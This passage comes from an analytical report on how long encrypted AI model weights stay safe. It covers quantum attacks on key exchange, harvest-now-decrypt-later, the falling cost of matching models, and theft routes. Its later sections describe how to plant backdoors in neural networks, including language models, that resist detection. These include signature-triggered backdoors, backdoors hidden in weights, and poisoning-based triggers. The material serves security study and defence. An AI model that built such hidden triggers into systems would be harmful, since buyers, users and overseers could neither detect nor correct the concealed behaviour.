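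Going from 500 atoms to 102,000 would take 7.7 doublings. If the largest error-corrected machine doubled in size every year from the start of 2026, it would reach that size in late 2033. If it doubled every two years, it would take until 2041. The required number of qubits may also fall. Gidney's improvement between 2019 and 2025 halved it about every 16 months, and if that continued, the dates would be about 2030 with yearly doubling and 2032 with doubling every two years. These growth rates are only illustrations. The machine must also keep its error rate low and run for months, with each round of checks taking a millisecond, while recent experiments needed several milliseconds.

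Manufacturers' targets fall in the same period. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, reports that IBM aims to have a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033 and that Quantinuum plans a fully error-corrected machine by 2029. Companies that sell quantum computers have an incentive to be optimistic, and a qubit count alone doesn't show that a machine could run Shor's algorithm.

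Elliptic-curve keys could be broken several years earlier. Pappalardo estimates that at most 30,000 cat qubits could break a 256-bit key in an hour. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) at the quantum computer maker IonQ estimate that 20,000 trapped-ion qubits would be enough to break one.

Public estimates may also lag behind what researchers know. Aaronson asked whether people should still publish better versions of the attack. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor RSA-250, persuaded him that they should, after giving those affected some warning, often 90 days. A government that finds an improvement in secret doesn't have to follow that convention.

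### The energy needed to break one key

Parker and Vermeer estimated the cost of the electricity a quantum computer would use to break a key. Google's and D-Wave's superconducting machines each draw about 26 kilowatts, nearly all of it for cooling, and IBM had announced a refrigerator that would hold 4,158 qubits. Dividing 26 kilowatts by 4,158 qubits gives 6.25 watts per qubit. At that rate, Gidney and Ekerå's 20 million qubits would draw 125 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a typical coal-fired power station. Breaking one key in 7.1 hours, the average runtime, would use 890 megawatt-hours and cost $64,000 at 2022 US industrial electricity prices.

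The estimate is very rough. It leaves out the ordinary computers needed for error correction, which would raise the figure, and savings from larger refrigerators, which would lower it. It also leaves out the cost of building the machine. Parker and Vermeer expect this kind of attack to remain limited to governments and large organisations for a long time.

At the same power per qubit, Gidney's 2025 machine would draw 5.6 megawatts and use about $48,000 of electricity per key. The cat-qubit machine would use less than $800 of electricity per key, if cat qubits need no more power than other superconducting qubits. Factoring RSA-2048 with GPUs would cost about $37 quadrillion at 2026 prices. Once someone has paid for a quantum computer, the cost of electricity is unlikely to stop them from using it on any valuable key.

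The number of keys a machine can break is a tighter limit. Running all year, the 2019 machine could break about 1,200 keys, the 2025 machine about 74, and the 102,000-atom machine fewer than four. Early attackers would have to choose their targets, which protects most people but probably not the owner of a valuable AI model. The enclave in the first section generates a fresh public key for each exchange, so an attacker has to break a separate key for every exchange they want to read. But if every exchange delivers the same data key, breaking one public key is enough to decrypt the weights.

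### Official dates for leaving RSA and elliptic curves

NIST's draft schedule would deprecate 112-bit public keys, including RSA-2048, after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. Under the NSA's published plan for US national security systems, new equipment generally has to support the agency's post-quantum suite, CNSA 2.0, from January 2027, and the transition is due to finish by 2035. Regulators are also pressing banks to replace RSA-2048 by 2035, according to Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*.

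NIST wrote its draft in 2024, when the standard estimate for a superconducting machine was still 20 million qubits. Some engineers now want to migrate sooner. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports that Google engineers think the world has less than three years to do so, or until about 2029.

A 2035 deadline for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography would be too late if manufacturers meet their targets for quantum computers and those machines can run Shor's algorithm. Replacement also doesn't protect a key exchange that somebody has already recorded, since they can keep the recording until such a machine exists. The exposure of model weights therefore depends on when the owner last sent a data key under RSA or an elliptic curve.

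### How far can owners trust the replacements?

ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum method for exchanging keys, relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Shor's algorithm doesn't solve them, and nobody has found another quantum algorithm that solves them efficiently. But nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than factoring. The main uncertainty is whether someone will find a much better attack, perhaps one that runs on an ordinary computer.

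The attack that broke SIKE and the attack on HAWK show that a post-quantum candidate can pass years of expert review and still have a serious weakness. Neither attack works on ML-KEM, and the one Anthropic published in November 2026 would need an impossibly large quantum computer. Even so, these attacks are a reason not to rely on a new method alone.

Owners can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker has to break both to get the data key. This protects against an unexpected attack on ML-KEM as long as no quantum computer can break the elliptic-curve part. An attacker who records the exchange and waits for such a machine will eventually have only ML-KEM left to break. An owner who controls both ends can avoid relying on ML-KEM by delivering a symmetric key on a physical device and using it to wrap all later keys with AES-256. The protection then depends only on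 AES and on keeping the device secure.

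## How long must model weights stay secret, and is their encryption the weakest protection?

An attacker who has an encrypted weight file and a recording of the exchange that delivered its key can keep both until somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to recover the key. The harm to the owner depends on how long the weights must stay secret. A model's commercial value probably lasts only a few years, because other developers learn to build equally good models for much less money. Personal data that the model has memorised may need protection for decades. But most thieves have no reason to wait, because they can try to take the weights from a machine that has already decrypted them.

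### Harvest now, decrypt later

NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* uses the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for recording encrypted data to decrypt it later. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* that these attacks target the public-key exchange. A quantum computer would therefore be little help to a thief who has the AES-encrypted file but no recording of the data key in transit.

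Keeping the recordings costs almost nothing. At the cloud price Blanco-Romero and colleagues use, $12.16 per terabyte a year, storing two terabytes of weights costs about $24 a year. Tape for the same file costs about $11 and can last more than 50 years. Storing 1% of the world's internet traffic would cost only about $1.1 billion a year. These figures exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic, which is substantial and varies greatly with the attacker's position.

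Blanco-Romero and colleagues also rehearsed the decryption by recording connections on their own test machine and altering the software to log the private keys that a quantum computer would find. With those keys, their programs decrypted the recorded data in all four protocols they tried, so the work that remains once an attacker has the private key is routine.

The number of keys an attacker has to break depends on the protocol. In an older mode of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, an attacker who breaks one RSA key can read every session recorded under it. Newer versions create a fresh key for each session. SSH, which administrators use to control remote machines and copy files, can also change keys during a session. At the most frequent setting in the tests, it changed keys about every 127 kilobytes.

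An owner who sent two terabytes of weights that way would use about 16 million keys. At an hour per key, one quantum computer would need about 1,800 years to recover the whole file. But if the owner encrypted the weights under AES before sending them and then delivered the 32-byte data key in a separate short session, the attacker would have to break only one key exchange.

It is unclear how often anyone collects encrypted data to decrypt later. The NSA stated in December 2026 that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. Two months earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* described such collection by governments as rumoured. An expert named Cheng told Tech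 Monitor that he could not definitively label any incident as an attack of this kind, and that intelligence agencies would never identify one because that would reveal how they had detected it.

The security engineer Ross Anderson mentioned the Venona project to Tech Monitor as a historical precedent. American codebreakers spent decades decrypting Soviet messages they had recorded in the 1940s, which they could do because the Soviet Union had reused pages of its one-time pads. Nobody has publicly documented a similar case involving model weights.

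### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time have to change their encryption well before a quantum computer arrives. The rule named after him uses three lengths of time. Let x be the shelf life of the data, y the time the owner needs to move to new encryption, and z the time until somebody can break the old encryption. The data is safe only if

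x + y < z

The owner keeps sending secrets under the old method for y years, and the last one must stay secret for another x years. If somebody has already stolen a file, y is zero, so the file is safe only if x is less than z.

The table applies this to weights with shelf lives of 2 and 15 years, assuming the owner sent the data key protected by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. It shows how many years an attacker could read the weights while they still needed to be secret. The three dates for the quantum computer come from the growth rates in the previous section. All dates refer to the end of the year.

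| Owner sends the key in | Shelf life (years) | Machine in 2030 | Machine in 2033 | Machine in 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 2035 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2035 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

A file stolen in 2026 with a two-year shelf life is safe whichever of the three dates the quantum computer arrives. With a 15-year shelf life, it is safe only if the computer does not arrive until 2041, just as the shelf life ends. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to set a deadline, subtracting the shelf life from the quantum computer's arrival date. For a 15-year secret and a computer arriving in 2033, the deadline was 2018.

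The sending dates of 2029 and 2035 are realistic times for a migration to finish. Google aims to finish its own by 2029, and the US government has told civilian agencies to move their most important systems by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. Earlier, simpler changes of encryption took more than a decade. An AI developer that controls both ends of its connections should be able to move faster than a government.

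The main weakness of the inequality is that it treats z as a known date. In 2015, Mosca himself estimated a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. No machine that could do it is known to exist, but that is little evidence for or against his forecast, since he thought a break by 2026 was unlikely. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite expert surveys that put the chance at roughly 50% within 15 years.

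By those surveys' estimates, a file that must stay secret for 15 years has about a 50% chance of being exposed. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 4.5% a year, and a file that must stay secret for two years would have about a 9% chance of exposure. The two-year figure is probably too high, because existing machines are much too small to break the encryption.

Other methods of timing a migration give different answers. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison by Baradziej, who traced the disagreements to how each method represents the quantum computer's arrival, what discount rate it uses, and whether it counts an interception as immediate harm or only as harm when somebody decrypts the data.

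If the data key was never sent using public-key encryption, z is much longer, and even a 15-year secret would be safe unless someone found a much better attack on AES.

### The falling cost of matching a model

A thief wants the weights because building the model would cost more than stealing it. If the cost of matching a model that cost C to build falls by a factor g each year, then

cost after t years = C / g^t

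For a $1 billion model, this gives the following costs.

| Years after release | 3 times cheaper each year | 6 times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 5 | $4.1 million | $130,000 |

A threefold yearly fall in the cost of recreating a model equals a loss of 1.6 bits a year on the scale used for keys, and a sixfold fall equals 2.6 bits. Cheaper hardware reduces the strength of a fixed key by about half a bit a year, so the cost of recreating a model, measured in bits, falls three to five times as fast as the cost of breaking the key.

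Both rates are plausible. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better training methods had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of 49% yearly growth in chip performance per dollar, this implies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year, with a range of 2.7 to 7.9.

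This range is probably too narrow. The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, and training methods have changed since. Errors in the yearly rate also compound, so doubling the rate from 3 to 6 changes the five-year cost 32-fold. The $130,000 is not a forecast of what a complete replacement would cost, because it covers only computation. A competitor must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate. But copying a model through its answers could make matching it cheaper still.

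A competitor also saves money by learning how the original developer built its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, which includes training techniques and design know-how. Some insights can be passed on in a brief conversation. RAND judges algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories. If the training techniques leak, the model may therefore be worth much less than it cost, even if its weights stay secret.

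Published models may further shorten the time that stolen weights stay commercially valuable. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In late 2024 it had estimated a lag of about a year, using a different method. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one, a thief who only wanted a capable model no longer benefits from the theft. But these estimates rest on benchmark scores, and an open model with the same average score may still be worse at the task the thief needs it for. The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing their best models.

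The formula gives another estimate of the shelf life, the time until matching the model costs no more than stealing it. If a theft costs $10 million, a $1 billion model has a shelf life of 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. If the theft costs $1 million, the shelf life is 6.3 years at the threefold rate and 3.9 years at the sixfold rate. A commercial shelf life of two to six years therefore seems reasonable.

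### Secrets that outlast the model's market value

Language models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it, including names, addresses and private messages. Buying or building an equally capable model doesn't give an attacker this information, so falling training costs don't shorten the time it must stay secret. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite a confidentiality period of 25 to 50 years for healthcare records. A model trained on such records would need protection for just as long unless its developer could show that it had not memorised them.

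The weights also stay sensitive while copies of the model are in use. Attackers who have the weights can test millions of inputs on their own machines without the owner noticing, find ones that make the model fail, and use them against the copies still in use. A car or an industrial controller may run the same model for ten years or more, long after better ones exist. Replacing the model would end this risk, so the owner has some control over how long the weights must stay secret.

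It is harder to estimate how long the weights of a dangerous model must stay secret. A model that can find flaws in software becomes less useful to an attacker as people repair those flaws, but help with making a biological weapon could stay dangerous indefinitely. Keeping one set of weights secret prevents this harm only until somebody publishes another model with the same capability and equally weak safeguards. If other developers hold back such models, the weights could need to stay secret for 15 years or more. A developer can't know when encrypting the weights whether others will hold theirs back.

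### Stealing weights without breaking the cipher

The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways of attacking model weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* reports that they fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, gaining physical access, attacking through suppliers and recruiting staff. Few of these require the thief to break a cipher.

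Nevo and colleagues also divide attackers into five levels and propose a set of defences meant to stop each one. The weakest attacker is roughly one skilled person with several days and up to $1,000. The next three levels have budgets of up to $10,000, $1 million and $10 million, and the strongest is a top-priority government operation with up to $1 billion. These budgets are what an attacker can spend on an operation, so they only roughly indicate what a successful theft costs. Defences that stop a criminal group with $1 million may still fail against a government that spends $10 million.

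A developer may run decrypted copies of a model on thousands of machines. An administrator or intruder who controls one of those machines can read the weights from its memory if it doesn't use an enclave. An enclave protects the weights from someone who controls only the machine's ordinary software, unless the code approved to run inside the enclave leaks them. SecurityWeek lists enclaves among the study's recommendations, along with strict limits on who and what can access the weights.

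Enclaves are also much weaker against someone who can open the server. In autumn 2025, academic teams published several attacks that place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The board for one attack, Battering RAM, cost about $50, and the equipment for another, TEE.fail, cost less than $1,000. The attacked enclaves always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker could recognise repeated values or put old ones back. The TEE.fail team extracted keys that processors use to sign proof of what code they are running. With such a key, an attacker could forge that proof and obtain the data key.

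The prices cover only equipment. An attacker also needs skill and physical access to the right kind of server, which in a guarded data centre may mean bribing an employee. Intel and AMD exclude this type of attack from what their enclaves protect against. An owner who sends weights to a data centre abroad therefore relies mainly on its guards and staff to stop the host government from taking them.

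### Reading weights from power consumption

A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes, and attackers have used this to extract cipher keys since the 1990s. They record one trace of the chip's power consumption for each of many known inputs. For every possible value of a small part of the key, they predict how the power consumption should vary between traces. The value whose predictions best match the traces is probably right.

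In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could recover all the weights of a trained image classifier. They simulated the power traces instead of measuring them, and at first added no noise.

| Target | Layers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier, working copy | 8 | 5,000 |
| Small classifier, every weight exact | 8 | More than 150,000 |
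| VGG-11, working copy | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, working copy | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Recovering every weight of even the small classifier took at least 15,000 times as many traces as recovering an AES key, a difference of about 14 bits. One reason is that neural networks round their results as they multiply each input by a weight and add the product to a running total. Suppose the total is 8 and the next product would be 0.0100 with the right weight and 0.0101 with a slightly wrong one. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues used, numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so both sums round to the same value and an attacker can't tell from the power trace which weight is right. AES doesn't round, and it has a nonlinear step that makes even a slightly wrong key guess produce very different values.

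The other reason is that a classifier discards information. Its early layers receive varied images, but many values in the later layers are zero or similar. A weight whose input is always zero never affects power consumption. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces needed for a working copy grew exponentially with the number of layers.

A working copy is much easier to get than an exact one, because rounding hides small errors in the weights. Even a partial attack helps, because attackers who recovered the first layers could train the rest with less data, and the resulting copy was better for finding inputs that fooled the original.

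Noise made the attack far harder. Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulated noise to that of an earlier attack on a real GPU and gave the attacker 12.24 million traces of another classifier, EfficientNet-B0. The attack exactly recovered 34% of the weights in the classifier's first layer and less than 2% of those in the second. They think the current technique is unlikely to scale to large language models, which can have around a hundred layers. But they didn't test a language model, and they left open whether models that use whole-number arithmetic would be easier to attack.

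An attacker close enough to measure a chip's power use has a better target in the AES key, because some chip has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. Real chips are noisy and often have defences against power analysis, so finding the key would take more than ten power traces. But the key would decrypt every weight exactly, however many layers the model has.

### The cheapest route sets the margin

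An attacker who wants a model as good as the owner's can decrypt a copy, steal a usable one or build another. The margin therefore depends on the cheapest of these:

margin = log2(lowest of the three costs ÷ attacker's budget)

The table applies this to a newly released $1 billion model and an attacker with $10 million. The decryption costs come from earlier sections and assume the attacker already has the encrypted file. The theft row assumes defences that fail against operations costing more than $1 million.

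| Route | Cost in 2026 | Margin (bits) | Loss per year (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an AES-128 key | $7 × 10^22 | 53 | 0.5 |
| Factor an RSA-2048 key on GPUs | $37 quadrillion | 32 | 0.5 to 1, until a quantum computer exists |
| Recreate the model | $1 billion | 6.6 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Steal usable weights | $1 million | −3.3 | No steady rate |

Against ordinary computers, encryption is by far the strongest of these protections. Replacing AES-128 with AES-256 would add 128 bits to the first row but wouldn't increase the model's actual margin. Better protection against theft would help until stealing the model cost as much as recreating it. If the owner raised the cost of theft to $1 billion, the margin would be 6.6 bits in the first year. Five years later, it would be between −1.3 and −6.3 bits, because the attacker could afford to build an equivalent model.

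A quantum computer could make decryption the cheapest option for someone who already holds the encrypted file and the recorded key exchange. Breaking one RSA-2048 key on Gidney's 2025 design would use about $48,000 of electricity, though the attacker would also need access to a very expensive machine. By the end of 2033, matching the $1 billion model from 2026 would cost about $457,000 at the threefold rate or $3,600 at the sixfold rate. If the quantum computer existed by then, decrypting the old file might save some money at the threefold rate but would be pointless at the sixfold rate.

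The comparison changes if the attacker wants personal data from the model's training set. Recreating the model wouldn't supply that data, so the attacker would have to decrypt the weights or steal them. If the owner protects the working copies from theft, or deletes them when retiring the model, breaking a recorded key exchange could be the cheapest way to get the data for decades.

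## Why does a learned system have no key length?

Each bit added to a cryptographic key doubles the work of a brute-force search but adds almost no work for the user. Model weights and watermarks have no comparable setting. The work needed to attack them depends on quantities that are harder for the owner to increase, such as the number of weights or the length of a text.

### Exponential and polynomial attack costs

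Suppose that finding a k-bit key takes 2^k operations and attacking a learned system of size n takes n³. If attackers get 1,000 times more computation, adding ten bits to the key restores its safety margin, because 2^10 is 1,024. To restore the learned system's margin, the owner has to make n ten times larger. If n is the number of weights, the new model takes about ten times as much computation to run, and more to train.

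| Increase in attackers' computation | Bits to add to the key | Growth in n if the attack costs n³ | Growth in n if the attack costs n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 10 | 10× | 32× |
| 1 million× | 20 | 100× | 1,000× |
| 1 billion× | 30 | 1,000× | 32,000× |

Step counts such as n² and n³ are polynomial, while 2^k is exponential. An attack that takes n³ steps gives a security level of 3 × log2(n) bits, so each doubling of n adds only 3 bits. Reaching 128 bits would require an n of 7 trillion, and reaching 256 bits would require 5 × 10^25, whereas AES goes from 128 to 256 bits with 16 more bytes of key.

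Cheaper hardware weakens both protections by half a bit a year. To make up for ten years of this, the key needs 5 more bits, while n has to be 3.2 times as large because the work of the attack grows only as n³. RSA has the same weakness against a quantum computer, because the number of operations in Shor's algorithm also grows as the cube of the key length.

A polynomial attack can still be impractical. If an attack takes n³ steps on a model with n weights, a trillion weights would require about 2^120 steps. But the owner chose the number of weights for the model's performance, and can't easily increase it when somebody finds an n² attack.

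### How copying a model differs from finding a key

Codebreaking and machine learning are closely related, as Rivest pointed out in *Cryptography and Machine Learning* in 1991. A codebreaker tries to work out an unknown decryption function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and a learning program does the same with other functions. The secret key corresponds to the function to be learned.

A good cipher's outputs look random to anyone without the key, even if they can choose the inputs. A model has to give its users informative answers, and a copier can use each answer as a training example. But a copier without the weights has to send queries to the owner's service, which can limit or refuse them, whereas a thief with an encrypted file can search for the key in private.

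Codebreakers usually need the exact key because, as Rivest notes, ciphers rarely have good approximations. Decrypting a file with an AES key that has one wrong bit out of 128 produces noise. But a copied model that gives the original's answer 95% of the time may be nearly as useful, and someone removing a watermark only has to weaken it until the detector misses it. In the power-analysis experiment described earlier, making a working copy of a classifier required far fewer traces than making an exact one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that almost all cryptosystems rely on exact arithmetic and that looser constructions have nearly always been insecure.

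A developer can change a watermark key for future text, but text already published keeps the old watermark. A stolen file also stays encrypted under its old key, but its owner could have used AES-256 from the start, leaving a margin for decades of growth in computing power. A text has limited room for a watermark, so the developer can't build in as large a margin.

Many public-key schemes also come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Each failed attempt to solve that problem is evidence that the scheme is secure. AES has no such proof, but cryptographers have attacked AES itself for more than 25 years. Copying a model doesn't require solving a well-studied problem, so there is much less evidence about how hard copying is.

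Some functions are probably hard to copy. Rivest describes a proof by Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov that no efficient program can learn certain classes of logical formulas, even one that chooses its own queries, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA are hard. The proof works by hiding a cryptosystem inside the formulas, so it doesn't show that an ordinary language model is hard to copy.

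### Proofs for large sizes and costs at real sizes

Even a proof may not give a security level in bits. Asymptotic security means that, as the size n grows, every polynomial-time attack eventually has a negligible chance of success. It doesn't relate n to the resources an attack actually needs, as *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) points out. Concrete security gives an attacker's chance of success for the size in use and a stated amount of computation.

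An exponential attack can take far fewer steps than a polynomial one at a given problem size n. At n = 2,000, an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs about a million, while a polynomial attack that takes n^12 steps needs about 2^132. The exponential attack starts to take more steps only when n passes about 17,000.

A reduction can also lose bits of security. If turning an attack on a scheme into a solution of the hard problem multiplies the work by 2^40, a problem with 128 bits of difficulty guarantees only 88 bits for the scheme. *Formalization of security* (2026) calls such a reduction loose. For stream ciphers designed to survive partial leaks of their internal state, *A Time-Success Ratio Analysis of wPRF-based Leakage-Resilient Stream Ciphers* (2015) reports that proving 80 bits of security required components with more than 400 bits, which no AES key provides. The ciphers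 may be much stronger than the proofs guarantee.

### Triggers protected by a digital signature

A model can contain a secret with a key length if somebody builds cryptography into it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with a hidden backdoor, which lets the model's maker get any output they want by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company could sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. In this case, the company holds the secret and the bank is trying to find it.

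A simple version divides the input values into n groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. If the results match a secret n-bit pattern, an added part of the network sets the output. A random input matches with probability 2^-n, while the network's maker can get any input to match by flipping the signs of at most n values. But anyone who reads the network can find the pattern and use it too.

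The signature version fixes this. The added part treats some of the input as a message and some as a digital signature, and takes over only if the signature is valid. The network contains the public key for checking signatures, while the maker keeps the private key for creating them. A common elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long and provides about 128 bits of security. Hiding it in the lowest bits of a 224-by-224 colour image would change at most 0.3% of the values.

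Someone who can only query the model can't efficiently tell it from the original. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find a new input that sets off the trigger, even with the weights and examples of other such inputs. But the weights may reveal that the model checks signatures, so the bank could discover the trigger and reject the model. The trigger is also only as secure as its signature scheme, so one built on HAWK-256 would have lost 26 bits of security when Claude's attack appeared.

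*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the idea on image classifiers and also proposed using it to watermark models and control access to them. The paper reports considerable computing overhead, and the schemes work only if users can't see the weights.

More training may not remove a signature trigger, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the trigger survive it. The bank could instead run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This can disable a trigger without finding it, but only if the noise is larger than the changes the trigger makes to the input, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

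### Triggers hidden from people who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed triggers that no efficient test can detect, even one that has access to the weights and training data. Their proofs cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. In one kind, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The maker follows the normal training procedure but draws the random weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the model's decision.

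Detecting the altered weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof for the other kind of network relies on sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Both triggers are easy to reuse, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret. Bogdanov and colleagues add that, for the cosine network, people without the secret can efficiently create even stronger misleading inputs.

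Their own trigger works in deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. Adding a secret pattern to an input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the maker can disguise a large change to the input. When n is much larger than m, no test can reliably detect the altered matrix, even with unlimited computation, though a brute-force search could find the pattern.

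The proof gives a much weaker guarantee at the size they tested, where n was 784 and m was 256. The bound on how far altered and honest models differ grows as √(m/n), which is 0.57 here. If the theorem's unspecified constants and logarithmic factors came to one, a test could tell the two apart correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure to future work.

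*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The method adds a faint trigger signal to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. The proof compares the altered model with a clean model with the same kind of noise added, so a buyer with the original weights could still see that somebody changed them.

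| Trigger | Where it works | Proof covers inspection of the weights? | Reusable after seeing one input before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any model | No, queries only | No |
| Random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Two kinds of one-layer network | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Some deep networks | Yes, when n is much larger than m | Yes |
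| Sparse signal (Choudhary and colleagues) | Pre-trained image classifiers | Yes, against a clean model with added noise | Yes |

Language models are harder to cover. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes transformer triggers that nobody can efficiently activate without the secret, even with access to the weights, though an inspector may still detect them. Another method hides a trigger by representing the whole network as a logic circuit and scrambling it, but Choudhary and colleagues consider this impractical.

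### Why training can't install a strong key

All these makers write the secret into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a maker who only supplies labelled training examples can't get the same protection. If a training program can turn labelled examples into a working trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the trigger too, so the maker can't install a trigger that is too hard for that defender to learn.

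Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. With the easy trigger, the model had to react if the number in one secret position was at least 512. There are 16 possible positions, so the secret has 4 bits. With the hard trigger, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret multiplier, add the results, divide by 1,024 and react if the remainder was at least 512. The 16 multipliers make up a 160-bit secret.

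| Trigger | Maker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4-bit secret | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard, 160-bit secret | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the hard trigger, the maker's models with 10,000 triggered examples got 82–87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The secret is 160 bits long, but that is not a proven security level, because lists this short are hard mainly for the usual training methods. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get.

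An ordinary model also comes from running a training program on a set of examples. A competitor with similar data can run a similar program, so matching the model shouldn't cost much more than training it did, however many weights it has.

### Estimating erosion from the best known attack

Without a formula for the cost of an attack, a defender can keep a record of the cheapest known one. If it cost A at the start and B after y years, then

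bits lost per year = log2(A / B) / y

Suppose copying a certain model cost $1 million in 2023 and $2,000 in 2026. The model has lost 9 bits of security, or 3 a year. Pricing the 2023 attack on 2026 hardware shows how much of this loss came from cheaper computing. If cheaper computing removed half a bit a year, it would account for 1.5 bits and better methods for the other 7.5.

The comparison works only if the target and the standard of success stay the same. Researchers can compare factoring records for numbers of different lengths because the number field sieve has a running-time formula. An attack that needs little compute on a small model is much weaker evidence about a large one. *GAUGE* (2026) notes that concrete security figures assume fixed limits on time and queries, so the record also has to specify the attacker.

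A margin calculated this way is only an upper bound, because an undiscovered or unpublished attack may need less computation. Bogdanov and colleagues tried three simple algorithms on matrices with 100 inputs. Their secret pattern changed the output 200 to 400 million times less than the best pattern the algorithms found, but a better algorithm could narrow that gap. Choudhary and colleagues found that three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Another detector might do better, since their proof rules that out only for large enough networks.

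The record sets no such limit on how fast security can be lost. A flat record may mean that an attack is hard or that few people have looked for one. The record for HAWK-256 shows a sudden loss when Claude's attack appeared, but the scheme had never had more than 38 bits of security.

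## How much computation does it take to recover weights from a model's answers?

Model extraction means computing a model's weights, or close equivalents, from its answers to chosen inputs. Unlike the power measurements described earlier, it needs no physical access. For some small networks, it takes minutes or hours on ordinary computers. The computation required has fallen since 2020, mostly because of new mathematical ideas, one of which removed a search as large as trying every AES-256 key. Nobody has publicly extracted a whole language model this way. A competitor who only wants a working copy can train another model on the original's answers, which takes much less computation.

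### Solving a network with one hidden layer

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Most published attacks target networks that use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its output changes linearly with the input as long as no neuron switches between on (positive) and off (zero). When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly. The inputs where this happens depend on the neuron's weights, so an attacker who finds enough of them can work out the weights. The AES cipher has no such linear regions, because changing a single input bit scrambles the whole output.

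Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack on these kinks. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

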